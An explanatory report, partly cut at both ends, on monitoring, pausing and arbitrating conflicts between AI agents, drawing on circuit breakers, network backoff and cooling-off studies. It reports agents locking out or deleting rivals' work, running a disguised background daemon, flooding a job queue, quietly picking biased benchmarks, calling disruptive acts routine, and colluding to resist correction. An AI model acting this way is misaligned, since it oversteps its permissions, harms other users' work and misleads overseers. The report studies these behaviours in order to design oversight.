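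Sumi and colleagues checked their scores with much less labelling. They judged 30 articles at each of eight scores, 240 in total. An owner could do the same with past interactions between agents and set the threshold at the score where the share of real conflicts is high enough to justify the response. This would show how many alarms are correct, but not how many conflicts the monitor misses. For Wikipedia, Sumi and colleagues estimated that measuring missed conflicts reliably would require tens of thousands of judgements.

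Owners could also create labelled conflicts by giving test agents incompatible tasks, as Anthropic did. The outcome would be clear, but a threshold that works on these conflicts might not work on accidental ones. Methods that learn what is normal need no labelled conflicts, but they flag unusual behaviour whether or not it is harmful.

Training a monitor to warn earlier is risky when the labels are poor. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, trained a model to recognise trouble from earlier points in a conversation. With good data, it gave earlier warnings and lost only a little accuracy, but with noisy data its performance fell sharply.

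A monitor doesn't need a statistical threshold for the most severe actions. Its owner can set it to raise an alarm the first time one agent removes another agent's access or deletes that agent's only copy of something. Some of these alarms will be false, such as when an agent has orders to close an old account, but the owner can list those exceptions. For actions that are easy to undo, the monitor can wait until the agents have reverted each other's work several times or their actions have become more severe.

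## Do automatic pauses stop runaway interaction between machines?

Automatic pauses can interrupt a runaway exchange between machines, but they do little about its cause. The recovery from the flash crash of 2010 began just after a five-second halt, although nobody can show that the halt caused it. Prices kept falling after four longer halts in March 2020. China withdrew its circuit breaker within days of introducing it. In computer networks, short random delays work well, but long penalties meant for unstable connections have sometimes been applied to the wrong ones. Almost all of this evidence comes from markets and networks. The main case involving AI agents is Anthropic's job-queue experiment, and Anthropic doesn't report testing a pause in it.

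### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell about 9% in 13 minutes and rebounded within minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length and adds its own analysis of every trader's transactions.

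At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company's program tried to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. According to *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), the same seller had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using methods that also depended on price and time.

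The rule was flawed because the program's own sales could raise the volume that set its pace. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, and the program sold faster in response. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than before, according to the regulators' figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

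Such a rule speeds itself up if each contract sold changes hands more than about 11 times before it reaches a lasting buyer. If the last minute's volume was *V*, the program sells 0.09*V* contracts. If each changes hands *m* times, those sales create 0.09*mV* of new volume, which is more than *V* when *m* is above about 11. This is the same kind of threshold as *ab* = 1 in the booksellers' price spiral, and here too the programs were following their rules. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading didn't change as prices fell. But the high-frequency and other short-term traders never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they couldn't absorb a sale of 75,000.

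By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the number that morning. At that moment, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds.

The pause was a safeguard against chains of stop orders. A stop order becomes an order to sell once the price falls to a set level, so one sale can trigger the next. The exchange's software halted trading if such a chain would move the price by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent. During the five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the software executed no trades. It then set a new price by auction, as it did at the start of each trading day. Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and by 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its earlier level.

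### Why the recovery doesn't prove that the pause worked

The timing suggests that the pause helped, but the price might have recovered anyway. It had fallen so far that the contracts were a bargain, and longer-term investors had already bought about 50,000 of them during the fall. The pause's effect is hard to isolate because there was no second E-mini market that traded without one.

If the pause helped, it was probably by giving buyers time to return, because it didn't stop the original seller. FOW reports that the mutual fund company's program kept selling until 2:51, by which time prices were rising. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, so it sold most of the remaining 40,000 afterwards.

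Most individual shares had no similar pause, so they offer a rough comparison. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades, across more than 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a cent. But many of these trades came from small investors' stop orders, so the lack of a pause wasn't the only difference between the shares and the E-mini. A better test would compare many falls that just triggered the safeguard with many that almost did. The chairman of the CFTC said the same safeguard also acted on two currency futures that day.

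The market as a whole also had a circuit breaker, but it never halted trading. The Dow had to fall 10% to trigger it, and the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the crash began.

### The American halts of March 2020

After the flash crash, the exchanges lowered the thresholds for halting trading across the market and extended the hours when those halts apply. Trading in American shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 13% triggers another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The index reached the 7% threshold four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

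| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

These figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by American exchanges with advice from large trading firms. The group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Prices changed less from second to second after trading resumed, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. In *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, also reports that selling pressure eased. Both assessments come from bodies that represent the exchanges running the halts.

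Calmer trading after a halt is weak evidence that the halt worked, because breakers trigger at extreme moments, which tend to be followed by milder ones anyway. Three of the halts also came within five minutes of the opening, when trading is often unsettled. The index fell further after all four, which isn't surprising when investors were reacting to a real pandemic. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working as it approached the halts. Vereckey quotes him in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* as saying that the market "probably would have been fine" without them.

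### The magnet effect

A pause can also cause the rush it is meant to prevent. If traders expect a halt to stop them from selling, they have a reason to sell first, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy's *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* cites models, including one published by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam in 1994, in which the effect becomes more likely near the threshold that triggers a halt.

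*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the same market with and without a breaker. In the model, holding a share becomes riskier as a halt approaches, because its owner may be unable to sell if bad news arrives during the halt. Some investors therefore want to sell early, and the price has to fall to attract buyers willing to take the risk. The lower price is closer to the threshold that triggers the halt, which increases the pressure to sell.

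They then examined E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market neared the threshold, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased, as the model had predicted. But a market that has fallen almost 7% is already under severe stress, so some of these changes would probably occur without a breaker. In the model, they can remove the breaker and keep everything else the same, but they can't do this with the trading records.

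China's experience fits the theory better than America's. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It was triggered on two of its first four trading days, and the authorities then withdrew it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to new information and contributed to higher volatility. The narrow gap between the thresholds may have made this worse, because after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop all trading until the next day.

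Something similar happened in the United States on 27 October 1997, when trading first halted after prices fell about 4.5%. Prices dropped again as soon as trading resumed, and 24 minutes later they reached a second threshold, which closed the market for the day. The working group says that setting the thresholds low and close together may have added to the selling.

Evidence against the magnet effect comes mostly from March 2020. The World Federation of Exchanges reports that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The working group notes that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching the 7% threshold for a halt, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the next threshold, 13%. But the Golub Center describes the falls before the halts as large and accelerating, and considers the magnet effect "in play".

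Four halts can't settle this disagreement, and three of them provide very little evidence about it. On 16 March, the market reached the threshold one second after opening, which left no time for a rush during normal trading hours. The index approached the threshold slowly only on 18 March, over about two hours. Studies of price limits on individual shares and futures also have conflicting results. The magnet effect is therefore a plausible risk, but its size is uncertain and probably depends on where the threshold is set.

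AI agents could have a similar reason to rush. Suppose they know that a harness will freeze a shared server after the tenth change of version. The agent whose version is live when the pause starts keeps the server until it ends, so each agent has a reason to make the tenth change itself and then lock the others out. In Payne's nuclear simulations, GPT-5.2 escalated much further when it faced a deadline, although the scenarios also differed in other ways. The harness could reduce this incentive by restoring the original version during the pause, so that no agent gains from making the last change.

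### Random exponential backoff

Computer networks usually handle competing machines by delaying each one separately instead of stopping them all. On early Ethernet networks, for example, many computers shared one cable, and two messages sent at the same time corrupted each other. If both computers waited exactly one second and tried again, their messages would collide again. Each computer therefore waited a random time, chosen from a range that doubled after each collision. This method is called random exponential backoff.

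After its first collision, a computer waited for 0 or 1 time slots, chosen at random. After the second it chose from 0 to 3, and after the third from 0 to 7. For two computers, the chance of another collision fell from 1/2 to 1/4 and then to 1/8, so the chance of colliding on all three retries was 1 in 64. If many computers were competing, the range kept growing until there were enough slots for most of them, without anyone having to count the computers or assign turns.

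The random choice matters as much as the doubling, because identical machines that double a fixed delay keep waiting the same length of time. Copies of one AI model tend to make the same choices, so an agent that picks its own "random" delay may pick the same one as its copies. The harness should generate the delay randomly instead.

#### The job queue

In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second instead of backing off. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

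One such program makes 108,000 requests an hour. It could instead wait a random time after each refusal, between zero and a limit that starts at one second and doubles each time until it reaches 64 seconds. The average wait would soon settle at 32 seconds, and the program would make about 120 requests an hour. The same proportional reduction would cut the 2.4 million requests to fewer than 3,000.

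This calculation shows how much backoff could reduce pointless traffic, but not whether it would get more jobs through. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted. If it could accept only 117, backoff would save computing power but leave the same number of jobs waiting.

Backoff also fails if one agent ignores it. Suppose ten agents wait an average of 32 seconds between requests while an eleventh sends 30 requests a second. When a slot becomes free, the eleventh agent will be the first to ask about 99% of the time. The others then have a strong reason to copy it. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum might let agents agree on good practice, but says that this depends on their instructions, their motives and the model. It would be more reliable for the queue to give each agent a numbered place in line, so that agents gained nothing by asking more often.

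In a conflict over shared state, the same rule would limit the number of rounds. If an agent in the migration experiment had to wait one minute before its first reinstallation, two before the second, four before the third and so on, it could reinstall its program only seven times in four hours. That would slow the cycle and give a person more time to notice it. The rule wouldn't make the agents' instructions compatible, or stop an agent from using one of its seven reinstallations to lock out the others.

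### Route flap damping

Backoff delays a machine after each failure, whereas route flap damping keeps a record of past instability. The separate networks that make up the internet announce to one another the routes they can use to deliver data. If a connection keeps failing and recovering, its route "flaps", and each change spreads to routers (the machines that direct traffic) in other networks. Damping lets a router ignore an unstable route until it has been stable for a while. RFC 2439, an internet standards document published in 1998, describes the method.

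Under settings that were once common, each change adds 1,000 penalty points to a route, and the total halves every 15 minutes. The router stops using the route when its total passes a threshold, such as 2,000, and accepts it again when the total falls to 750. If the penalty is *P* at the last change, the route has to wait for

*t* = 15 × log₂(*P*/750) minutes

Three changes in quick succession bring the total to about 3,000. This falls to 1,500 after 15 minutes and to 750 after 30, so the route stays out of use for about half an hour.

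Because the total keeps halving, old faults gradually stop counting. If a route changes once every half hour, its total is never much above 1,333 and it stays in use. A route that changes every minute soon passes the threshold and stays out of use until it settles down. Unlike a fixed 15-minute halt, the pause therefore lasts longer when a route has recently been more unstable.

Route flap damping could keep a route out of use long after engineers had repaired an ordinary fault. Mao, Govindan and colleagues showed in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (2002) that a route withdrawn once and then announced again could stay out of use for up to an hour. When a route disappears, routers try other paths one after another before they give up, and they announce each attempt. A distant router can receive several announcements about a single fault and count each one as new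 instability.

RFC 7196, published in 2014, recommends a threshold of at least 6,000 points for operators who want to use damping, or 12,000 for the more cautious. These newer settings are milder because they spare routes with only a few changes, but the routes they catch may wait longer. The formula gives a wait of 45 minutes from 6,000 points and an hour from 12,000.

A harness could use the same method on changes to a shared file, but it could make the same mistake. If it counted every repair in a chain like the one in *CoAgent* as a new offence, agents fixing a single problem could all lose access. Counting mutual reverts would be safer.

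If agent A deletes B's program and B restores it, a penalty based on the number of changes affects both equally. The harness could instead stop everyone from changing the file. It then wouldn't have to decide who is at fault, but a hostile agent could trigger this block by provoking a few quick reverts.

### Choosing when a pause begins

Even a well-chosen fixed threshold can become too sensitive over time. When the American circuit breakers began in 1988, trading halted if the Dow fell 250 points, which was 12% of the index. By October 1997, the exchanges had raised the figure to 350 points, but the index had risen so much that this was less than 5%. The exchanges switched to percentages the following year. A limit of 20 messages a minute between agents could become outdated in the same way as agents get faster. A limit set as a multiple of the agents' normal rate would adapt, but it would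 also rise if the agents escalated slowly enough for the monitor to treat each new rate as normal.

The size of a price fall is also weak evidence of whether a market is working. Chen recommends setting the threshold relative to a market's usual volatility and looking for more direct evidence of disorder before halting trading. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019), a trigger based on volatility weakened the magnet effect compared with one based on price. Similarly, a busy group of agents may be doing useful work. Evidence that they are undoing one another's changes, or using methods that are harder to reverse, is a better reason to stop them than high activity alone.

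All the market breakers described here have public thresholds, so we can't tell from them whether secret thresholds would prevent a rush. Traders can plan around a public rule and check that the exchange applies it fairly. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the trigger when a breaker protects a shared resource, but agents that trip it repeatedly could estimate the threshold. As a compromise, operators could publish what the harness measures and vary the exact threshold at random. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI agents.

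### Choosing the length and scope

The right length for a pause depends on what has to happen during it. The first American circuit breakers stopped trading for one or two hours. In 1996, the exchanges halved these times because they could process large numbers of orders faster, and the current halts last 15 minutes. In 2010, a five-second pause was enough for trading programs to submit new orders. But according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee warned that five seconds could be too short after a major news event.

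A harness may need only a few seconds to show agents what has happened, while their owner may need hours to read the record and change their instructions. A pause can be useful even if the agents would make the same decisions afterward. The Golub Center notes that a halt gives a market's systems time to catch up and check that traders can pay what they owe. A harness could use the time to save a copy of each agent's work, so that deleting the live version wouldn't destroy it permanently.

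A pause also has to cover every route through which the conflict can continue. In March 2020, the share markets halted automatically, but the CME manually stopped trading in the related futures after hearing of each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during that time. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts began.

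With agents, the gap could be much larger, because stopping the model in its harness doesn't stop the programs it has already started. The polling programs in the job-queue experiment could have kept sending 30 requests a second, and the migration agents' programs for shutting down competing work could have kept running. A pause therefore has to act on the shared system, for example by making the server read-only. This is simple if one owner controls the server, but harder if the agents and systems belong to different organisations.

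### Restarting after a pause

If everything restarts at once from the same position, the rush may resume. Stock exchanges therefore reopen with an auction, which collects orders during the halt and matches them at a single price. They can also restart in stages. Since October 2020, share-index futures have resumed trading five minutes before the shares, which gives traders an early indication of prices.

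The reopening on 16 March 2020 was the least orderly of the four. The halt came so early that most S&P 500 shares hadn't yet had an opening auction, so traders had few recent prices to go by. More individual shares hit their own price limits and paused again than after any of the other halts, especially in the first half hour.

A harness could run a version of the auction for agents. During the pause, each agent would submit the next change it wanted to make, and the harness would check whether the changes were compatible without making them, much as exchanges match orders before trading begins. In the migration experiment, the harness would have received three programs in three languages for the same place on the server. It could have kept the server frozen and passed the dispute to someone who could choose. If the changes were compatible, the harness could let them through one at a time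 and pause again at the first mutual revert.

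## Would a cooling-off period change what an AI agent does next?

A cooling-off period probably won't change what an AI agent does next unless something else changes during it. People sometimes retaliate less after a delay, although the size of the effect varies between experiments, and compulsory cooling-off periods in Canadian labour disputes had little effect on strikes. A language model that resumes with the same text has no anger that could fade during the pause. Telling the agents about each other's instructions looks like the best use of the time, but the evidence for this is indirect, because the results on delay come from people and Anthropic's migration experiment had no condition with a pause.

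### How delay affects people

Researchers usually study this with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum such as €10. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Rejecting a low offer is a simple form of retaliation, because the responder gives up money to punish the proposer.

In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had 168 students play, half of them with a delay. Everyone filled in a questionnaire that took about ten minutes. Responders in one group decided on the offer before the questionnaire, while those in the delayed group saw the offer, filled in the questionnaire and then decided. The questions were about favourite colours, puzzles or social justice, and the topic made no significant difference.

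*Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) reports a larger experiment, run online with 1,250 people and a 24-hour delay. Proposers could offer either an even split or €2 out of €10. Responders made a decision and only then learned that they could change it the next day. Some people played for cash, and others for lottery tickets worth €1 each on average, whose €500 prizes made the stakes feel higher.

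| Experiment | Offer to the responder | Accepted without delay | Accepted after delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimm and Mengel, 10 minutes | €1 of €10 | 0% | 66% |
| Grimm and Mengel, 10 minutes | €2 of €10 | 16% | 75% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, 24 hours, lottery | 2 of 10 tickets | 72% | 79% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, 24 hours, cash | €2 of €10 | 57% | 61% |

The ten-minute delay had a far larger effect than the full day. But Grimm and Mengel had only 42 responders in each group, and only some of them received low offers, so their percentages are based on few people. *Prosocial behavior and gender*, which re-analyses their data, reports that acceptance of all offers rose from 73.8% to 89.4%, and that the effect appeared only in men.

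The day-long experiment is also weaker evidence than it appears from the average. In the lottery group, 11 people changed from rejecting the low offer to accepting it, and 3 changed the other way. Oechssler and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029, from a one-sided test that can detect only a fall in rejections. A two-sided test gives about 0.057, just above the usual limit of 0.05. In the cash group, 9 people changed to accepting and 6 changed to rejecting, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

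Nobody in that experiment had to decide again immediately, so we can't separate the effect of waiting from the effect of being asked twice. People's explanations suggest that reconsidering mattered. In the lottery group, nine of the 11 people who changed to accepting wrote something like "two lottery tickets are better than none." Responders who received the low offer reported similar anger whether they played for cash or tickets, so the tickets may simply have given the lottery group a stronger reason to think again.

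Other studies don't settle whether a delay reduces rejections. According to *Concession Bargaining*, a 2001 working paper by Bosman and colleagues, *Emotions, rejections, and cooling off in the ultimatum game*, found that responders' reported emotions correlated strongly with acceptance. That supports the idea that anger drives rejections but doesn't show that a delay would reduce them. *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate* reports that, of eight studies of timing in the ultimatum game, some found more acceptance after longer delays and some found no effect.

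*Concession Bargaining* also tested whether people reach agreement more often when the exchange is less heated. It had 288 participants, who tried in pairs to divide 650 points. Some reacted to each other's demands as they came, while others wrote down all their demands in advance. Writing demands in advance made no significant difference to how often pairs agreed. Giving pairs more attempts made them fail more often, in about 19% of negotiations with five attempts compared with about 9% with up to three. People with more attempts also made fewer concessions, so a longer process doesn't necessarily bring two sides closer.

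A delay that makes people more forgiving can also reward unfairness. In Grimm and Mengel's experiment, proposers dividing €10 would have earned the most by offering €5 without a delay and €1 with one. That €1 offer gave them a 66% chance of keeping €9, worth about €5.94 on average, compared with €5 from an even split. Proposers knew about the delay beforehand and made somewhat lower offers when there was one. If agents learn that a pause makes their opponents give way, some may provoke disputes to trigger a pause.

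### Compulsory cooling-off before strikes

In many Canadian provinces, a union had to wait through a cooling-off period before striking. *The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages* (Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy, 1999) examined private-sector negotiations involving at least 500 workers between 1967 and 1993. The rules differed between provinces and changed over time, so it could compare negotiations under different rules. About 16% of negotiations led to a strike, and the average strike lasted 59 days.

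Cooling-off periods were associated with slightly fewer and shorter strikes, but neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. Wages settled about 4% lower for every ten days of cooling-off, even though the rules were meant to be neutral. Provinces chose their own laws, so other differences between them may explain part of the wage difference.

The result fits one part of Cramton and colleagues' theory of bargaining. During the wait, the union can still put pressure on the employer, but its members keep working under the expired contract, so the employer's business keeps running and the union loses its strongest threat. But the theory predicts only a slight fall in wages, so it doesn't fully explain a 4% drop.

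### Why waiting alone doesn't calm a model

A pause alone doesn't change what an agent is likely to do next, because a model's reply depends on its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its context (the text the harness gives it), and waiting changes neither. If an agent has written that a rival is sabotaging its work and that it should lock the rival out, those sentences will still be in its context an hour later. Many harnesses choose at random among a model's likely replies, so the agent may act differently when it resumes, but that could have happened without the pause.

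This claim is only about the model, and its surroundings can still change during a pause. A person may fix the server, another agent may finish its task, or the harness may add a message saying that a pause took place. Even a timestamp could affect the next reply. But each of these changes could also happen without a pause, so it is important to find out which one affects what the agent does next.

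Some of the human results may carry over to AI agents if people changed their minds because they reconsidered their reasons. A harness can prompt a model to reconsider right away, because the model doesn't need time to calm down first.

### Clearing or summarising the context

Clearing the context removes the agent's accusations and its plans for revenge. In *The Memory Curse*, agents that could recall more past rounds had less cooperative intentions, which gives some reason to try clearing it. However, the migration agents began with no history of conflict and quickly assumed that others were obstructing them on purpose. An agent that loses its whole history and then finds its program missing may make the same assumption.

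A full reset could also remove information the agent needs to end the conflict. The agent would lose anything it had worked out about the cause. If it had left a program on the server that keeps shutting down a rival's work, it may not know about the program, and the rival would still see the attacks.

A factual summary seems safer than a blank context. It could list the original instructions, each change to the server, the programs still running and any access the agents have removed from one another. The harness should write the list from its own records, because a summary by the agent might present its suspicions as facts. For example, the list should say "Agent B replaced the program at 14:05" rather than "Agent B resumed its sabotage", which would prolong the dispute.

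### Telling agents about each other's instructions

Disclosure changes what the agents believe about the conflict. Many truces in Anthropic's migration experiment began when agents realised that their instructions conflicted, which is the best clue that disclosure would help. But the agents that worked this out may have been generally better at resolving conflicts, so the truces don't show what would happen if a harness gave every agent the same information.

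The harness should probably give the information to each agent directly rather than leave them to discover it by talking. In another experiment by Anthropic, groups of four agents chose between two options in situations such as hiring or buying property. The facts they all shared favored the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent each favored the right one. After a discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17–36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The agents weren't fighting, but the gap between the groups and the single agent suggests that talking during a pause may not be enough to bring out the decisive fact.

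Agents also differ in how well they notice lies. Anthropic had an agent make decisions using reports from four scripted sources, one of which lied at a set rate. The agent wasn't warned that any source might be unreliable, but it could compare the reports because they overlapped. At higher rates of lying, accuracy stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 but fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models. It would therefore be safer for the harness to give an agent a copy of its rival's real instructions, if the owners agree to share them, than for the agent to rely on the rival's own account.

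Disclosure might persuade the migration agents to stop and ask for help, but someone would still have to choose a language. It could also help an agent that wants to win by force, because knowing what a rival needs makes the rival easier to block.

### Asking agents to reconsider

Anthropic concluded that its models understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that agreement isn't proof, but lacked "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting." This suggests that a well-placed question asking a model to reconsider could help it use what it already knows, although Anthropic didn't test this in the migration experiment.

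The harness should ask something more specific than "Are you sure?" It could ask the agent to name an innocent explanation for its missing program, predict how the other agent will respond to its next move, and say who could undo the damage. Anthropic suspects that successful coordination depends on whether a model considers other agents' goals and foresees their reactions, and these questions address both. It blames the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on their failure to consider others' goals.

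Models can revise their view of their own actions. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a disguised background program. But recognising a problem doesn't always lead to restraint, as Claude Sonnet 4 showed in Payne's crisis simulations. A test should therefore judge the prompt by what the agent does next, not by how thoughtful its answer sounds.

### Giving a person time to arrive

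A person can change the conflicting instructions, and many of the migration agents asked for a human to intervene. If a round takes one minute and the owner takes an hour to respond, the agents could go through 60 rounds in the meantime. Freezing the disputed item for that hour would prevent those rounds even if it didn't change the agents' reasoning.

A pause meant to give a person time to intervene should end when someone makes a decision, not after a fixed time such as ten minutes. If the timer runs out before the owner has read the alert, the agents resume the same conflict. The harness also needs a rule for when the owner never answers, such as contacting a substitute or keeping the disputed item frozen while the agents do other work.

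The Canadian data offer some support for consulting the people a negotiator represents. Laws that required a majority of union members to vote for a strike were associated with a fall of more than 7 percentage points in the likelihood of one. The closest equivalent for agents would be to require their owner's approval before any step that is hard to reverse. Cramton and colleagues suggest that some unions had been starting strikes without majority support. An owner might likewise oppose their agent's attack on another agent and refuse to approve it.

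### Who gains from the pause

Restoring the original version during a pause removes the reward for acting last, but it still favours any agent that prefers the old arrangement. In the migration case, bringing back the Python program would put all three agents in the same position. But if one agent wanted to replace the program and another wanted to keep it, the one that wanted to keep it would get its way during the pause, and might have reason to trigger another. The harness could prevent this by refusing a second pause over the same change unless something new has happened.

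Agents can also use a cooling-off period to prepare. An agent could write a script that locks out its rivals as soon as the server reopens, and an agent with a bigger computing budget could prepare more. Cramton and colleagues cite a similar criticism of conciliation, the stage of official help with negotiations that came before Canada's cooling-off periods. Critics said the delay could "heat up" negotiations and give both sides time to get ready for a strike.

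Agents can also prepare for a settlement in self-serving ways. When the Mythos 5 agents held contests to decide which program would stay, one agent looked for performance tests that seemed neutral but would probably favour its own language, Rust. In its reasoning, it noted that it should avoid being seen as "metric shopping". During a pause, a harness could let agents exchange proposals and work on separate copies, but block new background programs and changes to anyone's access. A person should check the terms of any contest before it starts.

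Urgent work needs an exception, because a frozen server may have a security flaw or a fault that affects customers. The owner should list the permitted repairs in advance and limit the freeze to the disputed item. An agent shouldn't be able to get an exception just by calling its action urgent, since agents in *ClashBench* sometimes described disruptive actions as routine. The harness could automatically allow repairs that are on the list and easy to undo, and send anything else to a person.

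### An experiment with four arms

Researchers could test these ideas by adding pauses to the migration experiment. They would need a model and a task that normally produce a truce in about half of the episodes. Mythos 5 on the original task would be unsuitable, because nearly all of its episodes already ended in a truce.

The test would begin the first time an agent reinstalled its program after another agent had replaced it. At that moment, the software would assign the episode at random to one of four arms:

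| Arm | Ten-minute pause | What the agents have when they continue |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | No | The same context |
| Bare pause | Yes | The same context and no message about the pause |
| Cleared context | Yes | Only their original instructions |
| Disclosure | Yes | The same context, plus all three agents' instructions |

During each pause, the software would freeze the server, the agents and all their background programs, then restart them from the same point. It would also stop the experiment's clock, because losing ten minutes could put the agents under time pressure. In Payne's simulations, deadlines coincided with more escalation by GPT-5.2. Reviewers who didn't know which arm an episode belonged to would decide whether it ended in a truce and record any damage done before the truce.

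The number of episodes determines how small an effect the experiment can detect. Suppose a truce ends 50% of episodes without a pause (*p*₁ = 0.50) and 68% with disclosure (*p*₂ = 0.68). If *p̄* is the average of the two, 0.59, the number needed in each arm is about

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The value 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false positive in a two-sided test, and 0.842 sets an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). The formula gives (1.363 + 0.576)² / 0.18², or about 116 episodes per arm. With 120 per arm, the number Anthropic ran for each model, the power is about 81%. The four arms would take 480 episodes, or 1,920 hours of active running time if each episode lasted the full four hours.

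This calculation covers one comparison chosen in advance. If the researchers compared all three pause arms with the no-pause arm, they would have a higher chance of a false positive. Dividing the 5% limit by three would correct for this but reduce the power to about 67%, and they would then need about 155 episodes per arm to get back to 80%. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 50% to 60%, would take about 388 episodes per arm even for a single comparison.

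The bare pause is the most useful baseline for the other two kinds. If disclosure produced more truces than a bare pause, the researchers could attribute the difference to the information. If the bare pause did no better than no pause, that would fit the argument that waiting alone doesn't make a model less likely to escalate, but 120 episodes per arm couldn't rule out a modest effect. Even if exactly half of the episodes in both arms ended in truces, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −13 to +13 percentage points.

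A fifth arm, in which the agents received each other's instructions without stopping, would show whether disclosure works without a pause. If it worked as well as disclosure with a pause, the harness could give agents the information as soon as a conflict began, without delaying their other work.

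## When should an outside party decide the dispute?

An outside party should decide a dispute when the agents' instructions conflict and explaining this to them doesn't end the dispute. In most experiments with people, disputes were more common when an arbiter was available, but each dispute can do much less harm. Language models will often let a neutral third party decide for them if they can see in advance how it will act, although this was tested in simple games, not with agents that were already fighting. An AI arbiter can rule within seconds but may make the same mistakes as the agents, so it is better suited to rulings that a person can still reverse.

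### How arbitration works

If only the agents can refer a dispute to the arbiter, an agent that is winning by force has no reason to do so, and one that has lost its access may be unable to. A monitor could instead refer the case automatically after, say, two mutual reverts or a single lockout.

The arbiter needs evidence that neither side can edit, mainly the shared system's record of changes and the instructions each owner actually gave. Each agent should also see what the other has submitted and have one chance to reply, because the arbiter can't tell from a record of changes why an agent made them.

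The standard an arbiter uses can determine which agent wins. In Anthropic's migration experiment, an arbiter could have considered which program ran fastest, which agent started first, or which user had the authority to choose the server's language, and each standard might have produced a different winner. If all the agents have the same owner, the arbiter may only need to ask that person what they want.

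A ruling ends the conflict only if something enforces it. The harness could remove any programs that attack competing work and give only the winner permission to change the server. The losing agent also needs a new instruction, because its old one was to install its own version. Relying on agents to obey is risky even if each one normally accepts correction. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that such agents can form a group that resists correction.

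Appeals can correct mistakes, but they also prolong the dispute. A reasonable rule would allow one appeal to a person within a set time and require keeping a copy of the losing version until that time runs out.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a similar separation of roles for agents. One branch sets the rules, another does the work, and a third checks the results before anything irreversible happens. The design is untested, and the working paper hasn't been peer reviewed. It comes from a foundation whose system uses its own crypto-token.

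### Conventional and final-offer arbitration

In conventional arbitration, the arbiter can impose any settlement. In final-offer arbitration, each side submits a proposal and the arbiter must choose one. American baseball has used final-offer arbitration for salary disputes since the 1970s, and the United States has used it for some medical bills since 2022.

Suppose agents A and B share 1,000 hours of computing time. A offers B 400 hours, and the arbiter privately thinks B should get 520. The table shows what B receives if it demands 600 or 700 hours.

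| B's demand | Arbiter splits the difference | Arbiter awards what it thinks fair | Arbiter must pick an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 hours | 550 | 520 | 400 |
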